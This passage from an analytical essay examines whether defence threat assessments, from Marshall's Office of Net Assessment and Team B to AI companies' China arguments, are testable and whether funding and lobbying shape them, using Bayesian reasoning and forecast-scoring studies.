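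Net assessment can include forecasts. In a 1966 paper, Marshall said he had in mind estimating an opponent's military posture "and, in particular, his future military posture". His admirers Krepinevich and Watts say he anticipated the easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 and could see further ahead than most people in the government. If so, his work contained expectations that can be checked against events. Admirers who count the successes as foresight can't excuse the failures by saying that a diagnosis is not a prediction.

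An analyst can also avoid being shown wrong by keeping two theories available. In his early work Marshall argued that Soviet weapons programmes followed their own internal logic, and in 1999 he wrote that "every action creates a reaction". Each theory may be true of some weapons, but anyone free to choose between them afterwards can explain a build-up whether or not it follows an American one.

Another problem is that a forecast without a probability can mean different things to its author and its reader. Before the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, in which Cuban exiles backed by the CIA tried to overthrow Fidel Castro, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a thirty percent chance of working. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said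 he had expected people to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds, so even though the landing failed, nobody can say whether the forecast was wrong.

Numerical probabilities make it possible to refute a set of forecasts, but not a single one, since events with a thirty percent chance do happen. If an analyst gives a thirty percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and sixty of them happen, the analyst was badly wrong.

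Testable and untestable claims often appear in the same document. Team B warned of "the possibility" that the Soviet threat would crest between 1980 and 1983, but did not say how likely this was or how anyone would recognise it, so a quiet 1983 would not have contradicted the warning. Its forecast of perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 was testable and turned out to be wrong.

Secrecy doesn't make the office's claims unfalsifiable. Only one assessment in about 25 has been declassified, so outsiders can't test the office's work, but a person with the right clearance could compare its claims with what happened. Team B recommended much the same for the official estimates, arguing that only tracking them over time would show which mistaken methods caused the worst errors. The government could publish the scores and keep the texts secret. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this with Canadian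 reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*.

### The submarine detector that nobody had seen

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. From the mid-1960s the Soviet Union also worked hard on non-acoustic detection, which relies on other traces, such as a submarine's magnetic field or surface wake. A method that worked across the open ocean would have exposed American missile submarines to attack. From 1971 onwards, American estimates described this research as vigorous but concluded each time that it would not find the submarines on the scale needed. According to the 1975 estimate, it had "little potential" for success in the next ten years.

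Team B had some fair objections. The agencies admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet research, and American scientists had done little similar work, so it was hard to be confident about Soviet science over a period as long as ten years. Team B sensibly asked for a review by neutral scientists with access to evidence that the US Navy had not shared.

Team B wrote that, given how much the Soviet Union had invested, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." The obvious explanation is that the research had not worked. Team B suggested instead that "the Soviets have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more in the next few years. It said only that this "could be" so, but relied on it in the next sentence to call a forecast of no success illogical.

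Finding a Soviet submarine detector would have shown that Team B was right, but when American intelligence found none, Team B thought the Soviet Union might be hiding one. Team B also cast suspicion on colleagues who doubted the threat, suggesting that readers might wonder whether the agencies were protecting the American submarine programme. This reasoning would be faulty even if Soviet ships did carry such a device.

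Team B reasoned similarly about Soviet conduct. It held that Soviet leaders acted cautiously when the overall balance of power, which they called the correlation of forces, was against them, and boldly when it favoured them. On this view, risk-taking showed growing confidence, while caution showed only that the leaders were waiting. An analyst can test this theory by measuring the correlation of forces first and then looking at Soviet behaviour, but the reasoning is circular if the analyst infers the correlation of forces from that behaviour.

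The National Institute for Public Policy left out all ten technical papers, including the one on submarines, when it reprinted parts of the report in 2025.

### What an empty search is worth

Basic probability theory shows what Team B should have concluded. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that the secret detector exists. If it exists, an American intelligence search has a 60 percent chance of finding no sign of it, because the Soviet Union is good at hiding things. If it doesn't exist, that chance is 95 percent, with the other 5 percent allowing for false alarms.

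Imagine 1,000 such cases. The detector exists in 300 of them, and the search finds nothing in 180 of those. It doesn't exist in the other 700, and the search finds nothing in 665 of those. That makes 845 empty searches, of which 180 missed a real detector:

P(detector exists, given no sign) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21

So finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate from 30 percent to about 21 percent. The fall is modest, because the search often misses things, but five independent searches that all found nothing would bring the estimate down to about 4 percent. (Five searches with the same equipment are not independent. Whatever made the first one miss the detector would probably affect the rest.)

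A defender of Team B could dispute these figures. Soviet spending on the research might justify a higher starting estimate, but even from 60 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimate to about 49 percent. American intelligence may also have been much worse at spotting this technology than the example assumes, as Team B thought. If it would miss a real detector 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls only from 30 percent to 29. Even if concealment were perfect, so that a real detector never left a sign, the estimate would rise to just 31 percent, and only because searches occasionally produce false alarms when there is no detector.

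If something would be perfectly concealed, a search that finds nothing should therefore leave belief in its existence unchanged, and should almost never strengthen it.

### When silence is suspicious

Silence should raise suspicion only if it is more likely when something is being hidden than when nothing is. This condition is rarely met, but there is a famous example where it was.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must all be working on a bomb. Two years may be a slight exaggeration. Boris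 Dyakov's 2013 history of the Ioffe Institute's part in the Soviet atomic project says the papers stopped appearing in mid-1940, while *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says they stopped at the end of that year.

Flyorov's inference was good because he knew what to expect if there was no secret. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in several countries had been publishing on fission as fast as they could. If a secret bomb project made silence 90 percent likely, and scientists with nothing to hide would fall silent only 5 percent of the time, then silence should raise the suspected probability of a secret project from 30 percent to about 89 percent. As far as Team B reported, nobody had ever seen the Soviet submarine detector or noticed a series of published results suddenly stop.

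Even Flyorov's reasoning had a weak point, because physicists may also stop publishing when war moves them to other work. Nuclear research in the Soviet Union largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flyorov's teacher, Igor Kurchatov, spent the following months protecting warships from magnetic mines. An American who noticed the lack of Soviet fission papers early in 1942 and inferred a crash programme to build a bomb would have been wrong. If the war made silence 50 percent likely even without a bomb project, the same suspicion of 30 percent should rise only to about 44 percent. War work is a weaker explanation for the silence in American journals, because the papers stopped long before the United States entered the war.

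Flyorov was right about the British and the Americans, but only half right about Germany. German scientists had a secret uranium project, but the government essentially decided not to build a bomb, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Silence can show that a government is keeping work secret without showing how far the work has got, and the same would apply if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing on AI.

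It is not clear how much Flyorov's letter mattered. Linda Hall Library credits it with prompting Stalin to start a bomb programme. Holloway gives more weight to espionage and to a directive that a senior physicist drafted for Stalin in September 1942. Dyakov notes that the fate of the original letters is still unknown.

Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was possible. Soviet leaders had more urgent worries, because the Germans were advancing on Moscow. But Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap, because the material from his British spies seemed too good. Here the same error made a real danger look smaller. If Beria took accuracy as a sign of forgery, he would have trusted a report less the more accurate it was.

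### The defenders' reply

Defenders of net assessment can say that the critics have confused diagnosing a situation with prescribing a response or forecasting the outcome. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia hasn't prescribed anything, and may not know when the patient will recover. The diagnosis can still be tested, because it implies that an X-ray will show certain things, and if the X-ray is clear the doctor has to reconsider.

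Marshall's diagnoses had testable implications. A reliable Soviet budget showing a light defence burden would have been strong evidence against him, but the budget evidence of 1975 supported him. He also believed that Soviet leaders were pessimistic about the nuclear balance. The former Soviet officials whom BDM interviewed could have contradicted this by describing confident preparations to win a war, but they did not. Better information could also have overturned the émigrés' account of ethnic tension in the Red Army.

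A good diagnosis can be tested because it makes claims about trends, how a rival sees the balance and where the rival is weak, and each of those claims can be false. Desch therefore goes too far if he means that nobody could test a diagnosis. But a fair test also requires a diagnosis to be recorded before the outcome is known, and the public knows about Marshall's successes mostly because his admirers picked them out decades later. Those successes are weak evidence of skill without a list of his incorrect diagnoses, which his admirers have had little reason to compile.

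The medical comparison also fails for working assumptions, such as Marshall's "endless" competition, because no test could refute them. An office can reasonably base its plans on such an assumption, provided that nobody later cites it as a finding.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Critics also have trouble testing their claims. Suppose analysts warn of an attack, the government prepares, and the rival sees this and decides not to attack. The warning was correct and useful, but it now looks like a false alarm.

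An analyst might put the chance of an attack within ten years at 40 percent if the country does nothing and 10 percent if it prepares, while a critic puts it at 10 percent either way. If the country prepares, both expect a 90 percent chance of peace, so ten years of peace would not help show whether the preparations reduced the risk or made no difference.

Mandel and Barnes touch on this problem when they compare intelligence analysts with doctors. Doctors treat the patients they diagnose, and patients who recover seldom ask whether the original judgment was too pessimistic. Mandel and Barnes think analysts' judgments are easier to score because analysts don't intervene. Net assessors don't intervene themselves, but they write for a secretary of defence, whose job is to intervene.

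Some critics make the charge of threat inflation impossible to disprove. If a predicted Chinese missile force never appears, they can say that the Pentagon invented it, and if it does appear, they can say that American preparations provoked it. Either explanation may be true in a particular case, but a critic who is ready to give both, and won't say in advance which outcome to expect, can fit the charge to any evidence, much as Team B did with its claim that the Soviet Union was a threat.

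Not every false alarm can be excused as a warning that led the United States to prevent the threat, though. The excuse works only if the American response could have caused the outcome. Soviet leaders were waiting for a better missile, so nothing the United States did plausibly explains why the missile gap never appeared. Archives help because they can show what a rival planned before it saw the response.

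Ignored warnings offer another way to test a diagnosis, because no official response could have changed the outcome. By Krepinevich's account, officials did not act on the office's 2016 warning about munitions. The forecast proved accurate, but a former member of the office chose the example. A fair test would include every ignored warning, and even then the sample would be biased, because officials probably ignore the least convincing warnings most often.

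### Keeping score

Canadian evidence suggests that strategic judgment can be graded. Mandel and Barnes examined reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts rated the probability of each forecast on a scale from 0 to 10, but they removed these numbers from the finished reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts later determined whether the forecast events had occurred.

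Of the Canadian analysts' 1,514 forecasts, 94 percent gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. A stricter measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

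The analysts were mostly too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve the forecasts afterwards by making them more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent and 25 percent to 10. This reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Such caution can inflate small risks. An analyst who gives a 25 percent chance to attacks that happen a tenth of the time overstates the danger, although the same habit leads that analyst to understate the chance of very likely attacks.

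Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found the forecasts accurate but underconfident. Easy topics did not seem to be the main reason for the accuracy. Skill was as good among the reports' most authoritative judgments as among the rest.

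Forecasting skill also lasts, which it would not if the scores were mostly luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, analysed a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. People who did well tended to keep doing well. Training in probability helped, as did working in teams that shared information and explained their reasoning.

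American intelligence reports have proved harder to grade, because readers have to guess what probability the authors meant. Researchers asked people to make these guesses and compared them with an internal prediction market, but the guesses closely tracked the readers' own opinions about the events. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on that comparison, therefore doubts that the guesses measured the reports at all. The readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's. That suggests the reports contained useful information, but nobody could recover the authors' probabilities from the wording.

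None of this shows that net assessments are accurate. The Canadian team began with 3,881 judgments and scored 1,514 of them, or 39 percent. Mandel and Barnes set aside the quarter that explained why something had happened and another 15 percent that were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". About 16 percent of the rest used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to turn into a number, and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. Net assessment consists largely of explanations and conditional judgments. It also looks ten or twenty years ahead, while the longest Canadian forecasts ran for about a year.

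The Canadian study doesn't settle the dispute over threat inflation either, because Mandel and Barnes sorted the forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but not by whether they were alarming. A researcher could easily check this by taking every forecast of something bad and subtracting the share that happened from the average probability the analysts gave. If 50 unrelated forecasts of hostile acts each carried a probability of 40 percent, about 20 of the acts should have happened. If only 10 did, the analysts overstated the danger by 20 percentage points. If their probabilities were accurate, a gap that large would occur by chance well under one time in a hundred.

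### A net assessment that could fail

A testable net assessment would begin with at least two competing accounts of what the other country is doing, each written so that its supporters would accept it. For each account, the assessor would list things that somebody could observe by a certain date, and say how likely each would be if that account were true. The list has to include signs of weakness as well as strength, and at least one observation that would count against the most alarming account. Where the other country might hide something, the assessor would also state the chance that American intelligence would miss it, so that everyone knows beforehand how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

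A warning needs two probabilities for the predicted outcome, one if the government acts on the warning and one if it doesn't. Twenty-year forecasts need checkpoints every two or three years, or the assessor will have retired before anyone can learn from the result. Someone outside the office should keep the sealed predictions and score them. The office could still decline to recommend a policy, and the text could stay secret.

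The dispute over whether the Backfire was meant for use against the United States shows how this might have worked. Much of the 1976 argument concerned the aircraft's range, which was hard to measure. But Team B conceded that the Soviet Union had no large tanker fleet, that crews had little refuelling practice and that no Backfires were using forward bases such as Anadyr, in the far north-east. It replied that every Backfire had a refuelling probe and that a new tanker might be coming. The two sides could have turned these points into predictions for early 1984. The probabilities below are illustrative.

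| Observation by early 1984 | Chance if the bomber is largely for use against the United States | Chance if it is mainly for Europe and Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Enough tankers to refuel most of the force | 70 percent | 15 percent |
| Regular use of forward bases such as Anadyr | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| At least 450 Backfires built | 60 percent | 30 percent |

An official who began at even odds and treated the rows as independent could then update on the results. If all three predictions failed, the chance that the bomber was largely for use against the United States would fall to about 8 percent. If the factory built 450 aircraft but the tankers and forward bases never appeared, the chance would fall to about 24 percent, so a correct production forecast alone would not have been enough to support Team B's argument. The actual total of 235 aircraft, considered by itself, would lower the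 chance from 50 percent to about 36 percent.

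## Do threat assessments serve budgets and lobbying?

Poor methods could account for most of the errors described so far. The critics' third charge is that money accounts for some of them, but they often mix two claims. One is that money shapes assessments, because funders tend to get the kind of analysis they like. The other is that a frightening assessment helps an official or a company win money. If both are true, alarming assessments raise budgets, part of which then pays for more alarming assessments.

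Alarm and spending would also rise together if the threat were real, so the fact that they do proves little. A critic who claims that funding shaped an assessment has to show that analysts with different funding would have reached other conclusions or studied other questions. To establish that the assessment increased spending, the critic has to show that Congress would have spent less without it.

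### Marshall's contractors

The Office of Net Assessment bought much of its research from outsiders. In its *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (2022), the DoD Inspector General counted 92 contracts, worth $35.4 million, from late 2015 to the end of 2020. For 88 of them, the contractor proposed the study and the office decided whether to pay for it. Under such a system, a firm that wants more work can see which subjects the office pays for, so nobody has to tell it what to conclude. James Baker, Marshall's successor, wrote in a letter from the Office of Net Assessment to Senator Grassley (2020) that a plurality of the office's work over twenty years had concerned China and its military.

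Baker also broke down the 2019 research money by type of recipient. Small companies received 53 percent, large companies 12 percent and non-profit organisations 7 percent, and most of the rest went to universities and federally funded research centres. These figures don't suggest that arms manufacturers wrote the assessments. But a small firm may depend heavily on one client, while a contract for a few hundred thousand dollars matters little to a company as large as Leidos, one of the five largest recipients.

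The best-known recipient was the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), the think tank that Krepinevich led until 2016. Desch wrote in The National Interest that it reportedly got almost $3 million a year, or 40 percent of its budget, from Marshall's office. Witnesses before House committees have to declare their government contracts, and Thomas (2013), in *Disclosure Form for Witnesses Concerning Federal Contract and Grant Information*, declared that CSBA received $2.3 million from the office in fiscal 2011 and $1.8 million in 2012. The tax data in ProPublica's *Center For Strategic And Budgetary Assessments* list CSBA's revenue as $5.1 million and $5.9 million in those years. The office's share was roughly 45 percent in 2011 and 30 percent in 2012, but these figures are inexact because the government's fiscal year starts three months before CSBA's. Desch's percentage was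 about right, but his dollar figure looks too high for those two years.

A think tank that gets over a third of its income from one client has good reason not to annoy it. Krepinevich and Watts were on CSBA's staff in 2013, not long before they published their admiring book about Marshall, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat. Companies with a more direct interest in large budgets also fund CSBA. Its listed sponsors from the past five years include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX, along with the Palantir Foundation and Taiwan's defence ministry.

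One sponsored study looks like what the critics describe. The Nation's *The Man From ONA*, a hostile profile of Marshall from the late 1990s, reports that a RAND study for the office put China's defence spending at about $140 billion a year, more than twice other high estimates of the time. RAND may have been trying to please its client, but converting yuan at purchasing power parity can also produce a gap that large without any pressure on the analysts.

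### What Grassley complained about

Grassley became interested in the office because of Stefan Halper, a professor whom it had paid about $1 million for four studies of relations among the United States, Russia, China and India. Halper had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to Fox News, the inspector general found that the office had no evidence that Halper had made the trips or met the people described in the contracts. Baker replied that Halper had delivered what the contracts required.

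The inspector general's wider audit in 2022 examined 23 contracts worth $13.5 million and found that officials had wrongly approved invoices for $9.8 million, mainly because they had not kept proper records or supervised the work. Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had complained in 2016 that colleagues called some of the contractors' studies derivative and that one study copied a World Bank report.

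In a Senate speech, Grassley (2020), in *Office of Net Assessment*, objected that the office had produced no annual net assessment since 2007 and proposed halving its budget to $10 million. In a letter written a few months earlier, Baker had mentioned two large classified assessments since 2016. Both statements can be true, since two assessments in four years are not annual. In a later speech, Grassley (2022), in *Office of Net Assessment*, called the office a "slush fund" and complained that it had wasted millions while China developed hypersonic missiles. His criticism is almost the reverse of Posen's, because he thought the office did too little to assess foreign threats.

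Bad bookkeeping isn't evidence of bias either. An office that fails to check its contractors' work can pay for studies that understate threats as easily as for studies that exaggerate them. Two other facts are more relevant to the charge. The office did not require peer review of the studies it bought, because Baker thought overly formal review could discourage originality. It also classified the full list of its contracts, as Grassley (2025) complained to Hegseth. With that list, a researcher could check whether contractors who reported growing threats won more repeat business than those who did not.

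### From assessments to appropriations

Baker's letter provides the most direct evidence that assessments affected the budget. He wrote that Senator John McCain and Representative Mac Thornberry had praised one net assessment as decisive in educating Congress about the dangers of sequestration, the automatic spending cuts Congress adopted in 2011. Two other senators later asked the office to give the same briefing to new members. Baker was defending his office and may have overstated its influence, but he presented that influence as an achievement. He also said that the office's large assessments contained recommendations, which Marshall had wanted to leave to others.

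Earlier examples are less well documented. According to World Politics Review's *Strategic Horizons*, the Reagan administration used the office's reports on the military balance to argue for a major increase in spending. The Nation says that James Schlesinger did something similar in the 1970s, when an early study concluded that the CIA had underestimated Soviet military spending. Marshall came to think that this spending showed the Soviet Union was under strain, but a secretary of defence asking Congress for money could present it as a threat. In both cases the officials already wanted larger budgets, so the reports may have given them a better argument without changing what they asked for.

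Team B's findings were used more publicly. Newspapers had reported its conclusions by the end of December 1976, a few weeks before Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on cutting defence spending, became president. Paul Nitze had just helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that argued for a military build-up, and Richard Pipes was also a member. The two men could now tell the public that experts with access to the secret evidence shared their fears. Ronald Reagan later joined the committee, and as president he appointed about thirty of its members to his administration.

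This shows that campaigners used Team B, but nobody has established how much it affected spending. Carter cancelled the B-1 six months after the leak. The case for a build-up became much stronger in late 1979, when Iranians took American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter then proposed larger budgets before Reagan took office. The committee probably helped to prepare opinion for that change.

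### Does funding change what think tanks conclude?

Researchers in public health and nutrition have shown that funding can bias results, but there is much less evidence about defence. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) traced the funding of influential foreign policy think tanks, most of them in Europe and the United States, to see how many had links to nuclear weapons contractors or to governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They also interviewed people in the field, including a sponsorship manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems. Such a study can show who pays whom and how the people involved describe the relationship, but not what a think tank would have written without the money.

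Other researchers have acknowledged the same limit. In an article on nuclear funding in Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Quincy Institute's magazine, the researchers wrote that they did not know how the millions of dollars had influenced the think tanks' work, partly because few think tanks disclose which project a donor's money pays for. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and recommendations that would benefit the industry, but did not try to establish that one caused the other. Quincy, which also published Freeman's study, favors military restraint and so has an interest in the result.

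Funding from arms companies could correlate with hawkish views even if no analyst ever changed a conclusion. Suppose there are ten hawkish think tanks and ten dovish ones, all publishing what they believe, and arms companies fund eight of the hawkish ones and two of the dovish ones. Then 80 percent of the funded think tanks are hawkish, compared with 20 percent of the others.

The money could still affect the debate. If each funded think tank publishes two reports a year and each of the others publishes one, the hawks produce 18 reports and the doves 12. Hawkish reports rise from half of the total to 60 percent, although everybody involved is honest. Proof that funding tilts the debate therefore doesn't show that anyone is corrupt, and the money can make a difference even when an analyst truthfully says "nobody told me what to write."

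A better study would follow the same think tanks over time. When one gains or loses a large sponsor, readers who don't know about the change could score how alarming its reports were before and after, and compare them with reports from think tanks whose funding stayed the same. CSBA would be a good subject, since its income from Marshall's office fell by more than a fifth between 2011 and 2012.

### How AI companies have used China

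American AI companies have made similar arguments about China for nearly a decade, with far more money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a critical history of this lobbying. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for some of the policy research behind American chip export controls. Transformer discloses this and criticises that research anyway, which is a small piece of evidence that funders don't always get the conclusions they might like.

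In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual work.) Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One of the officials later concluded that Altman's claim about China was only a sales pitch.

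The following year, Mark Zuckerberg used China to argue against regulation, telling the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies wanted the government to buy more. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

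In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

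The fight over California's SB 1047 brought the argument into state politics. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a message to Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

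When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every policy proposal to it. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. The finished plan promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI for the government. But Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, before OpenAI replied, so the company was partly asking for things the White House already wanted.

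Companies have since begun trying to influence elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched one in August 2025 that has raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta started two super PACs and funds the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warn of a race with China. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and chip export controls.

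The last column of this table is an inference from what each company sells.

| Company | Its argument about China | What it wants | How that would help the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI | Data centres, government customers, freer use of copyrighted work | Faster growth and fewer claims from authors |
| Anthropic | China could pull ahead if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip export controls | Slower Chinese rivals and less competition for chips |
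| Nvidia | America wins when other countries use its technology | Looser chip export controls | More chip sales |
| Meta | Regulation helps Chinese competitors | Fewer rules and no patchwork of state laws | Lower legal costs |
| Palantir | Either America or its adversaries will own AI | More military AI | Pentagon contracts |
| Scale AI | China outspends America on AI | More military AI | Pentagon contracts |

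### What the Pentagon spends on AI

According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. That was an increase from about 0.11 percent to 0.21 percent of its total request. Palantir and Scale AI were lobbying for more during those years, but the technology was also improving quickly, and ChatGPT was released midway through the period. The Pentagon would probably have wanted more AI even if neither company had mentioned China.

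Later figures are harder to compare because the money is spread among drones, command systems and cloud computing. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3 percent of a national defence request of roughly $1 trillion. Much of that was for uncrewed aircraft and vessels, including airframes and engines that are not AI. For 2027 the administration asked for about $1.5 trillion. AI spending at ten times the 2024 figure would be only 1.2 percent of that.

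The newest request does show how strongly the Pentagon's leaders favour this kind of equipment. They asked Congress to provide $350 billion of the 2027 budget through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported that if Congress refused, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems. By August, three of the four responsible committees had marked up the request, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026).

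That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, also issued guidance on "Funding Palantir". Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, found that officials would not answer all the questions it raised. Few contractors are important enough to have a funding memo named after them, but Palantir may have become that important because its software works.

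### The replies

People accused of inflating a threat for money often answer, correctly, that a motive doesn't make a claim false. But if someone would make the same claim whether or not it was true, hearing it shouldn't make you more or less worried about the threat. Altman's interest in government money was a reason for the officials to ignore his word about a Chinese project and look for other evidence, but not to conclude that China had no project.

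The dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic complicates the charge. Both companies appeal to competition with China, yet they want opposite chip policies, so the China story does not serve only one policy. Washington has also moved between their positions, so no single lobby controls the argument. But every company in the table supports the policy that would help its own business. An official who accepted all of their claims about China would still not know whether to sell it chips.

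An inexpensive report can influence a large programme, so the small budget of Marshall's office, which his defenders can cite, does not measure its influence. The office spent up to $20 million a year while the Pentagon spent around $850 billion, or about two cents for every $1,000. It also had powerful supporters. In 1997 the secretary of defence, William Cohen, proposed to downgrade the office. According to The Nation, he was forced to back down by defence executives and hawkish members of Congress, led by Jim Roche, a former Marshall aide who worked for Northrop Grumman. When rumours of closure spread again in 2013, Representative Randy Forbes and three colleagues wrote to the Pentagon to defend the office. CSBA's tax filings list Forbes as an unpaid director from 2016.

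These friends could not stop Hegseth from closing the office in 2025, which suggests that its power was limited by then. But the closure is a poor test, because Hegseth's reasons seem to have had little to do with how the office assessed China. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged the closure at least partly political, because a Pentagon account had accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". It is more telling that the administration's defence requests kept growing after the closure, so large budgets evidently don't depend on this office.

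### Belief or salesmanship?

Sincere people can be wrong, and companies tend to hire and promote people who believe in what they sell. A policymaker therefore needs independent evidence about China even if every executive is honest. Sincerity matters more when deciding how far to trust someone on questions outsiders can't check.

One sign that a claim about a threat serves the speaker's interests is that it changes when those interests do. Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competition. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the new view also suited his company, which was facing regulation at home.

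A company could also give evidence of its sincerity by taking a position that costs it money. Nvidia could support a control that reduced its sales, or Palantir could publish evidence that China was behind in a field where Palantir hoped for a contract. Anthropic's support for chip controls is weak evidence, because Anthropic sells no chips. Its support for safety rules that bound it but not its Chinese rivals would be stronger evidence, unless the rules burdened its American competitors more.

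Investments are harder to interpret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI before China, and called for enormous spending on computing and electricity. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund would profit from a building boom whether or not China was racing, and it gives Aschenbrenner a reason to keep encouraging one, although investing on the basis of a forecast is usually a sign of believing it.

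Private records would be the most informative. If OpenAI's leaders believed in a Chinese AGI project in 2017, their internal messages should show them asking what it had achieved, who ran it and how it should change their own plans. If the project appeared only in requests for government money, the official who called it a sales pitch was probably right.

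## Is China in the AI race that Americans describe?

Someone who stands to make money by exaggerating the Chinese threat may still be right about China. The usual American account consists of four claims: Chinese AI is close behind American AI; the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first; whoever reaches it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival; and the United States must therefore hurry. A person can believe some of these claims without the others.

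The call to hurry depends on all three of the other claims being true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If the claims are independent and have chances of 80, 50 and 20 percent, the chance that all three are true is 8 percent. By the insurance argument, even an 8 percent chance can justify expensive precautions.

### The case for a race

In 2021 the national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that even a short lead might matter. Once AI can do AI research, he wrote, decades of progress could arrive in a few years, and a country only months ahead could end up with far better weapons than its rival.

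The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. As Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the plan makes "dominance in this global race" its main goal. It promises the winner more modest gains, namely the power to set standards and "broad economic and military benefits."

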